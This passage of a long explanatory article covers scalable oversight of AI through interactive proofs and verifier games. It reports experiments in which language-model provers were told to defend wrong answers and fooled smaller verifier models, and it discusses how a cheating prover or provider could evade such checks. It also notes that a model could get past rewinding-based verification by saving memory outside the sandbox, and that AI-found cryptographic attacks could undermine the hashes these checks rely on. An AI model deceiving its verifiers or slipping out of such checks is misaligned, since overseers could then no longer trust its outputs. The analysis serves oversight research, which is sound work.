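They also tried to measure worst-case performance by running each test item ten times and counting the items that the verifier got wrong every time. This count misses many bad cases. A program that the verifier gets wrong 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of being counted (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107).

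Kirchner and colleagues had also trained language models on the original game in 2024, mainly to make solutions easier for people to read. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool over several rounds of reinforcement learning.

### Language models and people as verifiers

A person who questions a chatbot is also a verifier, but one who gets tired and makes mistakes. In 2025 Zhang and Sedoc proposed the *Effective Verifier* assumption as a condition for such conversations to work. *Trust but Verify* summarises the assumption as requiring that the person can confirm valid responses and spot errors before reaching a fatigue limit of T rounds. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most q < 1, it survives all T rounds with probability at most q^T.

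That formula assumed independent rounds. With q = 1/2 and ten rounds, it gives a false claim about a one in a thousand chance of surviving. But suppose the person lacks the knowledge to fault half of the false claims and catches the rest in the first round. A false claim then has a 1/2 chance of surviving all ten rounds, because the last nine questions catch nothing more.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the assumption of independence. They require that, whatever has happened so far, the person carries out the next check correctly with probability at least c, and that a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q. A false claim then passes the round with probability at most

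q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and adapts its answers.

Their example is a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. In each round, the organiser checks one at random against the records. If the schedule violates only one requirement, a correct check misses it 99% of the time, so q = 0.99. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and reaching δ = 0.05 takes 332 passed checks, but the organiser is willing to do only 20.

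The random draw determines q here, but finding c requires studying people. Zhang and colleagues stress that a success rate averaged over participants or tasks is not enough, because c must hold at every point in the conversation, even when the prover presents accurate information in a way that makes it hard to check. Their experiments involved no people, and nobody has measured such a c.

They did measure how often one language model accepts another's wrong answers. The prover answered multiple-choice questions from two sets of hard academic problems, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and the verifier challenged it before giving a verdict. In most of the tests the prover defended the answer it thought best, but in two it was told to defend an answer it knew was wrong.

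| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | Honest mistakes | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | Honest mistakes | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | Honest mistakes | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | Deliberate | 12 of 198 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | Deliberate, knowing the verifier is smaller | 18 of 198 (9%) |
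| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | Honest mistakes | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | Honest mistakes | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA, Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes than of its deliberate ones. The samples are small, but a plausible reason is that honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the verifier is also likely to struggle, while the deliberate errors covered all 198 questions, including the easy ones. On HLE, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong answers but only 25% of right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenges what it partly understands and accepts the rest.

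Small changes in set-up also affect the results. For Sonnet and Haiku on the same 198 GPQA questions, *Trust but Verify* reports that 15.8% of the answers accepted unchanged were wrong, or 10.1% when the verifier was prompted to challenge first. Zhang and colleagues report 6.5%. None of these provers had trained against its verifier. The deceptive ones were only instructed to deceive, so even the 9% figure doesn't show what the best adversary from a training process could do.

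### Soundness against restricted kinds of cheating

Researchers can also define the problem to exclude most cheats. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* does this for verifying that a company ran the model it claims to have run. The paper distinguishes three increasingly strong guarantees for its check of one random path through the committed record of a run.

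| Guarantee | Output the cheat may claim | Record it may commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Other-model soundness | That of a different model | The true record of that model's run |
| Strong other-model soundness | That of a different model | Anything |
| Full soundness | Anything far enough from the right output | Anything |

Other-model soundness fits a company that runs a cheaper model without saying so and does nothing else to hide the swap. The paper proves that the soundness error is at most ε_sep + ε_tst, where ε_sep is the chance that two models give clearly different outputs but have similar records, and ε_tst is the chance that the path check misses a clear difference between records. Both numbers have to come from experiments. The researchers compared, for example, two image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels, and also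 ran tests on the language model Llama-2-7B. The check distinguished the models on every path they tried.

The only evidence for the stronger guarantees is that the researchers' attacks failed. They tried to forge records by gradient descent and by working backwards from the desired output. They also swapped the most and least likely next words in the true model's output and adjusted the record to fit. None of the attacks succeeded over millions of paths, but the researchers warn that stronger ones may exist.

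A simple cheat defeats full soundness. The provider changes one value in a layer of N values and computes everything after it honestly. A random path goes through the altered value with probability 1/N. In a layer of 4,096 values, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, a client that checks one path per request would need about 12,300 requests for a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats every time. A provider that cheats only on one important request escapes with probability 99.98%.

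The paper says that its analysis of other-model soundness extends to full soundness for classifiers with two possible outputs, because a cheating prover can only flip the answer. This seems to be a mistake, since the prover can still forge the record, and changing one value just before the output may be enough to flip the answer.

Even full soundness, as the paper defines it, is weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, because full soundness averages over randomly drawn models and queries and does not count wrong outputs that are close to the right one.

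### What a measured rate can establish

Suppose a laboratory trains an adversary, freezes it and the verifier, and runs 3,000 fresh trials on false claims. The verifier rejects every one. If the true acceptance rate were p, a clean record would have probability (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.1%. In general, n clean trials give a bound of roughly 3/n. Some multi-round proofs in MERLIN-BENCH achieve a soundness error of 2^-24. Matching that would take about 50 million clean trials, and matching 2^-50 would take more than 10^15.

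The trials also have to be independent. If the laboratory ran each of 300 claims ten times, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the claim, it would effectively have 300 trials, which give a bound of 1%. Trials from the training run don't count, because the verifier was still changing in response to them.

More trials would tighten the bound, but only for this adversary and this distribution of claims. Suppose the verifier always accepts one in every 10,000 false claims. An adversary that defends false claims drawn at random gets 0.01% of them accepted, and 3,000 trials would show no failures 74% of the time. A stronger prover that can recognise the claims the verifier wrongly accepts, and defends only those, would succeed every time. The 3,000 trials put no upper bound on that prover's success rate, and the verifier's soundness error is 1.

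Testing more adversaries helps only a little. If ten different provers each fail to fool the verifier 3,000 times, a 95% upper bound on the success rates of all ten is about 0.18%, but it doesn't cover an eleventh prover. To extend the result to a new model, the laboratory needs a reason to think that one of its adversaries was at least as good as that model at finding false claims the verifier would accept. Wäldchen and colleagues make that comparison an explicit part of their bound, but nobody has a reliable way to make it for language models.

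A test that a verifier fails is more conclusive than one it passes, because the soundness error can't be lower than the rate at which any one prover fools the verifier. A single weak prover is therefore enough to show that a verifier is unsafe. Haiku, for example, accepted 18 of 198 deliberately wrong answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14% for its error rate with the prover and kind of question tested.

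For tasks with no formal verifier, measurement may be the only evidence available, and finding that a verifier fails 9% of the time is much better than not knowing. But even if only provers that training produces matter, a laboratory can't rely on one measured rate, because the next training run may produce a better prover. It would have to train new adversaries and repeat the tests for each new model, and the results would still depend on how well it searched for attacks.

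## What the weaker guarantee buys on the same task

Comparing the two guarantees fairly requires a protocol of each kind for the same task. Chen and colleagues provide both for computations that consult an oracle, such as a human judge. Giving up soundness against unlimited provers greatly reduces the verifier's computing, but the verifier still needs as many or nearly as many of the judge's answers, which are usually the expensive part.

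### Why an oracle breaks the standard proofs

In the sum-check example, the variables stood for 0 or 1, but the verifier finished by computing g(10, 7). Suppose that g depends on whether a person marked each of four passages in a contract as good or bad, and that x₁ and x₂ give the passage number in binary. The person can say whether passage (0, 1) is good, but there is no passage (10, 7). A polynomial that matches the four marks has a value at that point, but the verifier needs all four marks to compute it. With a million passages it would need a million marks, which is the work the protocol is meant to avoid.

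A protocol *relativises* if its guarantees hold whatever oracle the computation consults. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but the 2018 theorem that debate also reaches PSPACE does. According to Chen and colleagues, AISI's alignment team holds that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is too strict as a general rule, because some useful claims, such as the claim that a theorem has a formal proof, don't depend on anyone's judgement. But the requirement is reasonable for contracts, research advice and other work whose correctness does.

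### Limiting the prover does not remove the obstacle

No protocol can relativise for every computation and also let the verifier skip most of the questions to the oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for a random oracle, whose answers are like independent coin tosses. For every running time t, there are t-step computations that no verifier can check with far fewer than t questions to the oracle.

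In a simplified case, a prover falsely claims that the number of "yes" answers to a million yes-or-no questions is even. The verifier can ask the oracle only 1,000 of the questions. The prover picks one of the million at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves like an honest prover. Changing that one answer would make the claim true, and because the answers are random, the altered record looks as plausible as the real one. The verifier detects the change only if it asks that question, so the prover succeeds in cheating at least 99.9% of the time.

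This cheating prover needs no more computing power than the honest one, so any limit on computing power that excludes it also excludes the honest prover. Cryptography doesn't help either, because the cheating prover can commit to its altered record in a hash tree and never has to open any entry to two different values. The theorem therefore covers computationally sound interactive arguments as well as proofs.

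Verification can be short when the task has some structure. Barbara and colleagues mention earlier work on succinct arguments for special oracles, including a random oracle combined with digital signatures and an oracle based on random low-degree polynomials. Chen and colleagues use a low-degree oracle in one of their protocols. In the other three protocols, they allow any oracle and restrict the computation instead.

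### Robust computations

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Checking whether the number of "yes" answers is even is not robust. A majority vote is robust if the vote isn't close. If 600,000 of a million answers are "yes", it takes 100,000 changes to produce a tie, so the result stays the same when fewer than 10% of the answers change.

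When later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer can change all the questions that follow. The definition therefore counts only answers that are wrong for the question actually asked, so a single false answer that diverts the whole computation counts once.

Chen and colleagues find robustness natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could change doesn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make other tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

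Their own example, the legal contract, shows that this can be difficult. If a contract is acceptable only when every passage is correct, a single changed answer can reverse the verdict. Suppose it has 1,000 passages and 100 people judge each one. To make one bad passage look good, a prover has to falsify just over 50 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.05%. At that level of robustness, the argument system described below requires people to answer 4,000 questions, whereas asking one person about each passage requires only 1,000. Adding people per passage doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover has to falsify.

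Looser standards can tolerate more changed answers. If a contract needs only 90% of its passages to be good, one with 99% good passages still passes if almost 9% of the answers change. But some other contract will be close to the 90% threshold, where a few changes could alter the result, and Chen and colleagues require the same ε for every input.

The verifier must also know ε in advance. If it assumes ε is 1% when it is actually 0.1%, a cheating prover can falsify just over 1,000 answers in a million, and 200 random checks will miss them all about 82% of the time.

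Robustness is also different from accuracy. If nearly all judges share one of the biases AISI warns about, the majority answer is very robust but still wrong. The protocols guarantee only that the output follows from the answers the judges would give.

### The argument system

Suppose a computation makes ℓ = 1,000,000 oracle queries and is 1% robust. In the argument system, the verifier first picks a hash function at random from a large family.

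1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over this record.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a record with this root, and that the computation, given the answers in the record, asks the questions in it and reaches the claimed output.
3. The verifier asks the prover to open 2/ε = 200 random entries. It puts those 200 questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

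Kilian's protocol covers everything a computer can check, so only the oracle's answers need the spot check. If the claimed output is wrong, robustness implies that the record contains more than 10,000 wrong answers. The probability that 200 random entries include none of them is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. The hash tree prevents the prover from correcting an entry after the verifier reveals which ones it will check.

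Chen and colleagues round this up, with a small allowance for the cryptography, to a soundness error of at most 1/2 per run. By that bound, the verifier has to repeat the protocol 40 times, asking the oracle 8,000 questions, to reduce the error to 2^-40. Opening more entries in a single run takes fewer questions, and the same reasoning applies. With 2,759 entries, the chance of missing every wrong answer falls below 2^-40, but the cryptographic part then has to be at least as secure. Each opening takes 640 bytes in a tree with 2^20 leaves, so all 2,759 take less than two megabytes, plus the text of the questions and answers.

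An honest model may often fail this check. Chen and colleagues give the prover its own access to the oracle, so the honest record contains no errors. But a model can't ask people a million questions for each training label. It would have to predict most of the answers, and the verifier rejects if any opened answer is wrong. A model that gets one prediction in 1,000 wrong would pass 200 checks about 82% of the time, and 2,759 checks only about 6% of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but then it would need more checks to reach the same soundness error.

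### The proof system

A hash root doesn't bind a prover with unlimited computing power. But the verifier doesn't need the prover to commit to anything when the questions don't depend on earlier answers. The input determines the questions and the oracle determines the answers, so there is exactly one true record, even if nobody has written it down.

The protocol relies on an *interactive proof of proximity*, which lets a verifier check a claim about a long string while reading only a few of its entries. The verifier can reliably catch a false claim only when the string is far from every string that would make the claim true. Robustness ensures this distance, because if the claimed output is wrong, every record that leads to it differs from the true record in more than a fraction ε of its entries.

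1. The two parties run the proof of proximity for the claim that the true record leads to the claimed output. For a soundness error of 2^-σ, this leaves the verifier with a list of roughly σ/ε entries that it needs to read.
2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle to check the answer.
3. The prover shows that the computation really does ask these questions at these places. Since the questions depend only on the input, this is a claim about an ordinary circuit, and the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can prove it.

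If the prover sends a false answer, the oracle exposes it. If it sends a false question, it almost certainly fails step 3. If it sends only true entries, the proof of proximity almost certainly rejects the false claim.

Many tasks are adaptive, meaning that some questions depend on earlier answers. A judge might first say which clause governs a dispute and then whether that clause is valid. Chen and colleagues handle this by dividing the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on the input and on answers from lower levels. The verifier starts at the top level. After it reads some entries at level 2, a second proof of proximity shows that those questions follow from the level 1 record. Level 1 questions depend only on the input, and step 3 works as before.

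This would leave a gap, because the second proof shows only that *some* record close to the true level 1 record leads to the questions the prover sent. The steps between levels need not be robust, so nearby records may lead to different questions. The prover could choose the most favorable record after learning which entries the verifier requests.

Chen and colleagues close the gap with *checksums*, which the prover sends for every level at the start. Suppose a record has a million entries and the prover may deviate from the true record in up to 10,000 of them. Any two records it might choose then differ in at most 20,000 entries. If each entry is one symbol of a large enough finite field, a checksum of 20,000 symbols can distinguish any two such records. The checksum uses a Reed–Solomon code, which relies on the same fact about polynomials as the secret-point check of a stored file. No two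 suitable records have the same checksum, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't find such a pair.

The checksum is one-fiftieth as long as the record. A 256-bit hash root takes 32 bytes, but it binds only a prover that can't find collisions.

### What each protocol costs

The table lists the resources each of the four protocols uses, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. As before, n is the input length and D is the circuit depth.

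| Soundness | Task | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | ε-robust, not adaptive | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Statistical | ε-robust, adaptive with d levels | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Computational | ε-robust, adaptive | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Computational | low-degree oracle, adaptive | n | 1 | logarithmic |

The two proof systems have a soundness error of 2^-σ, but the figures for the robust argument are for one run with an error of up to 1/2. Reducing that error to 2^-σ multiplies the 1/ε factor in the number of oracle questions by about σ. On a non-adaptive task, both guarantees therefore require on the order of σ/ε questions, so accepting the weaker guarantee saves no human judgement. On an adaptive task, accepting the weaker guarantee reduces the number of questions by a factor of about d.

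The weaker guarantee mainly saves verifier computing time and shortens the messages. With ℓ = 1,000,000, D = 100 and ε = 1%, the term εℓD is 1,000,000, while 1/ε is 100. The verifier can reduce the total by assuming less robustness than the task has. A computation that is robust to changes in 1% of the answers is also robust to changes in 0.1%, so the verifier can run the proof system with any ε′ up to the true ε.

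| ε′ | ε′ℓD | 1/ε′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Setting the derivative of ε′ℓD + 1/ε′ to zero gives ε′ = 1/√(ℓD), which minimizes the total at 2√(ℓD). In this example the minimum is 20,000, and greater robustness can't reduce it. If the task's robustness is below 1/√(ℓD), the verifier can't use this value of ε′ and the total is higher. The argument system has no such lower limit, and its corresponding figure here is 100.

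But the verifier reaches this floor only by asking the oracle 100 times as many questions. If each question takes as long as w steps of computing, the verifier should minimise ε′ℓD + w/ε′, and the best ε′ becomes √(w/(ℓD)). For a fast database, w may be close to 1, so the floor matters. A person who takes a minute to answer uses as much time as tens of billions of computing steps. The formula then gives a value above 1, so the verifier should keep ε′ at 1% and accept the extra computing. A computer takes about a millisecond to run a million steps, so the stronger guarantee seems to add almost no time when the judge is human.

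The hidden factors could change that conclusion. A factor of (log₂ ℓ)³, for example, would be about 8,000. The table also omits the length of each question, which multiplies the εℓD term. With the logarithmic factor, σ = 40 and 1,000-bit questions, a million steps become about 3 × 10^14, which would take nearly four days at a billion steps per second. The argument system has hidden factors too, including a power of the security parameter. In every case, the theorems bound the honest prover's work only by a polynomial in the size of the circuit, which may be far too much in practice.

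Chen and colleagues did not implement any of the protocols. They list experiments as future work, including a study of which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Rewinding in place of hashing

A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), obtains most of the argument system's savings without cryptography. It lets the verifier save the model's state during the protocol and restore it any number of times. The verifier actually rewinds the prover, which happens only hypothetically in security proofs for Kilian's protocol.

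The prover encodes its record, along with the rest of the computation, so that any error spreads through the encoded string. It doesn't send or hash this string. To read a symbol, the verifier restores the model to the state it was in just after fixing the string and asks for that symbol alone. The model has no memory of the other requests, so its answer can't depend on them. The answers it would give from that state therefore form one fixed string, which is what the hash root was meant to ensure.

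For a soundness error of 2^-σ, the verifier needs on the order of σ/ε questions to the oracle. Up to logarithmic factors, its running time is proportional to σ(n + m + 1/ε), where m is the output length. Neither figure grows with the depth of the circuit or the number of levels. In general the verifier has to read the whole circuit once beforehand, but it can reuse that work for every later input. The computation needs to be robust only on the input being checked, so one close case doesn't rule out other inputs.

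This bound holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but only if the verifier can restore all of the prover's memory. A model that can write to a file or send a message outside the saved state could keep track of the requests and adapt its answers. A laboratory can meet the condition by running its own model in a closed environment, which isn't possible for a customer who reaches the model over the internet.

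Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote of its guesses on up to 2^26 (about 67 million) such views of an image. At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 questions to the oracle for a soundness error of 2^-40. The number is low because the task was unusually robust. The researchers selected images with at least 12.5% robustness on the smallest circuit, and median robustness was 30% or more at every size. At 1% robustness, the formula they used gives 2,828 questions, close to the 2,759 for the argument system.

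The verifier took longer than direct computation until the vote reached about seven million views, and at 67 million it took about an eighth of the time. The protocol would save time on much smaller tasks if the oracle were a person or a large model, because each answer would take longer than the table lookup used here. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation at the largest sizes. The experiment used honest provers, so the evidence for soundness is the theorem.

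In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues took Flock, an existing system that uses hash trees to prove ordinary computations, and replaced the hashing with rewinding. The prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because they could use a lower security setting. So cryptography doesn't always make the prover faster.

### One question to a low-degree oracle

The fourth protocol of Chen and colleagues assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial O over a large finite field, instead of requiring robustness. Any database can take this form, because some polynomial has the database's entries as its values when every variable is 0 or 1.

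1. The prover finds a polynomial G whose value at i is the i-th question, and computes F(z) = O(G(z)), whose value at i is the i-th answer.
2. It commits to G and F with a scheme that lets it later prove their values at any point.
3. It uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation asks the questions in G and, given the answers in F, reaches the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks a random point u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u) with proofs that they match the commitments. The verifier then asks the oracle for its value at G(u) and accepts only if this equals F(u).

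If the prover changes even one answer, F and O(G) are different polynomials. They can agree on at most S × deg(O) points, where S is the number of gates. With a million gates, an oracle of degree 20 and a field of 2^128 elements, the chance that u is one of those points is at most about 6 × 10^-32. A single false answer is as easy to catch as 10,000 of them, so the verifier could check whether the number of "yes" answers in a database is odd or even.

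G(u) is usually not a real question, so a human judge has no answer to it. For a database, someone trustworthy has to compute the polynomial's value at that point, which generally means reading every entry. One question in the table may therefore take far more work than one lookup. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

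The structure of the oracle would also help under the stronger guarantee. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE holds relative to an oracle if the protocol may also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle. Verification is therefore possible here without the weaker guarantee, but the weaker guarantee lets the verifier ask only one question and do little computing, even when the circuit is deep.

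### Certificates for statistical algorithms

On another task, the weaker guarantee extends what a protocol can cover without making it more efficient. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) studies algorithms that learn from data only through averages. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, can work this way because each step uses the average direction in which to adjust the model. An oracle returns each average to within a tolerance τ, and each query may depend on earlier answers.

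Because of this dependence, learning takes a lot of data. A question chosen based on earlier answers may reflect chance features of the particular sample, so answering k questions reliably takes roughly √k/τ² data points. Checking the answers takes far fewer. The learner publishes its result with a certificate that lists the k answers. A user reruns the algorithm with those answers, which fixes all k questions before the user looks at any data of their own. The user can then check every answer against a single batch of about log(k)/τ² data points. By a standard bound, about 96,000 points are enough to estimate a million averages of values between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, all at once and with 99% confidence, compared with about 26,000 for a single average.

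For deterministic algorithms, this certificate is statistically sound. A cheating prover with unlimited computing power can publish any answers, but they must match fresh data that it had no influence over. The guarantee applies to the user's data distribution, even if the learner trained on a different one.

Randomised algorithms are harder to certify because a prover that chose its own random bits could search for bits that lead to a bad result. Ngo and Kim compute these bits with a hash function, so soundness becomes computational and relies on treating the function as a random oracle. The loss in soundness grows exponentially with the number of times the algorithm draws fresh random bits, so their theorem covers only algorithms that draw them a constant number of times. The algorithm must also work when the errors in the averages depend on its random bits.

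The two guarantees require the same amount of data from the user and the same certificate length, up to constant factors. Under the weaker guarantee, a published certificate can also cover randomised algorithms. If a verifier is online to supply the random bits, an interactive version needs no hash function and keeps the soundness of the original protocol. Either kind of certificate reduces the data the user needs, but not the computing time, because the rerun takes roughly as long as the original algorithm.

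## Is a trained model bounded in the way the cryptography needs?

An interactive argument is sound only if the prover can't solve the hard problem the protocol relies on, such as finding hash collisions. A trained model is a finite machine, so it is limited in some sense. But the cryptographers' term "computationally limited" covers at least four different limits on a model, and a protocol may depend on only some of them.

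| Limit | Rough size | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Computation while answering | 2^61 operations | Attacking a hash function that the verifier picks at the start of the session |
| Computation spent in training | 2^89 operations | Attacking a hash function that everyone knows in advance |
| Size of the weights | 2^44 bits | Storing collisions or other prepared material |
| Skill at finding new attacks | No accepted measure | Replacing brute force with a shortcut |

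The answering figure assumes a model with a trillion weights that performs about two operations per weight for each token and writes a million tokens. An agent that can start programs on other machines can use their computing power as well. The training figure, about 5 × 10^26 operations, is the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest it had published as of September 2025. The leading models of 2026 have probably used more. The figure for the weights assumes a trillion of them at 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

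Designers can estimate a prover's computing power and memory and leave a margin. They can't do that for its skill, and most of the disagreement is about skill.

### Brute force against a 256-bit hash

A generic search for a collision in a 256-bit hash function takes about 2^128 evaluations. One evaluation of SHA-256, a widely used function of this size, takes around 2,000 (2^11) simple operations. If xAI had used all of Grok 4's training compute for hashing, on chips that hash as efficiently as they multiply matrices (real ones don't), it could have computed about 2^78 digests, with about a 2^-101 chance of a collision among them. The search needs 2^50 times as many digests. If the largest training run grew tenfold every year, closing that gap would take fifteen years.

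The margin that cryptographers can prove is much smaller. In the worked example for Kilian's protocol, the security proof guaranteed only that cheating with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success takes at least 2^82 steps, which is 16 times the 2^78 digests above. No known attack comes close to succeeding in so few steps, and longer digests restore the margin.

Brute force is therefore a poor reason to reject interactive arguments. A better one is that a capable model might not need brute force.

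### Two attacks found by a model

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic designs.

The first attack is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate in a competition for quantum-resistant signatures run by the US standards agency NIST. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could use it in an attack, but they left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Expert reviewers had not found one in two rounds of review over two years. Mythos found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

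For HAWK-256, the small test version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that an actual key recovery took three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for the two larger versions in logic-gate operations.

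| Version | Cost before | Cost after | Fall in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

The larger versions remain far out of reach, and the attack still takes exponential time.

The second attack is on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Mythos made the best attack on 7 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster, mainly by removing the need to guess one of 256 values. The attack remains impractical because the attacker would need the encryptions of 2^105 messages it chooses.

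People contributed little of the mathematics. The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. For AES, a researcher built the software in which the model generated and tested hypotheses, then sent a handful of short messages. The model's first runs ended with the conclusion that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and it began to look for new ideas only after the researcher messaged it to try harder. So if a laboratory prompts its model for an attack and gets none, it has learned little about what the model could find with better prompting.

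The HAWK attack is easy to confirm because it recovers real keys. The AES attack can't be run in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea the model had found in a week. Anthropic also consulted outside academics about both results. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the competition. They did so within 17 hours of the public announcement, although Qtonic Quantum notes that Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June.

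Neither result broke a deployed system. HAWK was only a candidate, the full AES remains unbroken, and the HAWK attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes. Both results also extend work that people had started.

They still matter for interactive arguments, because they show how suddenly an estimate of security can drop. Suppose an attack on SHA-256 collisions reduced the exponent by 41%, as happened with HAWK-256. Finding a collision would then take about 2^76 evaluations instead of 2^128, which is less than the 2^78 in the Grok 4 comparison. With 512-bit digests, the same proportional reduction would leave 2^152. This is not a forecast, because a hash function such as SHA-256 has no lattice symmetry to find. Anthropic reports gains of only less than tenfold, or under 3.4 bits, on each of the two hash functions it names. One is SHA-1, an older standard for which researchers had already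 found collisions, and the other is Poseidon, which was designed for proof systems.

### What followed in the autumn

Birch relays an October 2026 post from the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI had just released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and none of the 376 on its list concerned cryptography. The post says sources suggested that the big AI companies had begun quietly testing whether their internal models could break important protocols.

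On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on *module lattices*, whose extra algebraic structure makes cryptography faster and keys shorter. NIST's new standards for encryption and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use module lattices. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, but researchers had expected these problems to take exponential time. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson concludes that, if the result is correct, two of the main structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard".

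However, the algorithm is useless at the sizes in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of leading cryptographers, finds that the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports the group's view that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers call the attack completely impractical.

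The July and November results show why "polynomial time" is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. The exponential attack on HAWK recovers keys for the small version in an afternoon, while no computer that fits in the observable universe could run the quasi-polynomial attack on module lattices against the smallest real keys.

Some claims of major breaks have also turned out to be wrong. In April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography in general. Experts found an error in it after eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. In July 2026, Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum computing, drafted another such algorithm. Keyfactor reports that about two weeks later three researchers proved that his approach couldn't work. In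 the days before Anthropic's November release, rumours spread that a laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA, which much of online banking relies on. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that nobody has found a practical break.

Cryptographers disagree about how reassuring this is. Aaronson told AFP (*AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*) that "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the timing is nearly ideal because standards bodies are still choosing among new schemes and can drop the weak ones. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that companies should be encouraged to attack cryptography with their best models, because only that would make people trust it more.

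That trust depends on laboratories looking for attacks and publishing what they find. AFP relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". His caution is understandable, but it makes the absence of published attacks weaker evidence that none exist. A company that forbids such tests also can't find out whether its own model can break the hash function, which it needs to know if it wants to use an interactive argument to oversee that model.

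### Which hard problem to rely on

A designer can at least choose what the prover would have to break. Kilian's protocol needs only a collision-resistant hash function, and an unstructured one such as SHA-256 looks safest. SHA-256 mixes its input through many irregular steps, which leaves an attacker little algebraic structure to exploit. The evidence that collisions are hard to find is that decades of attempts have produced no known attack on the full function that does much better than generic search.

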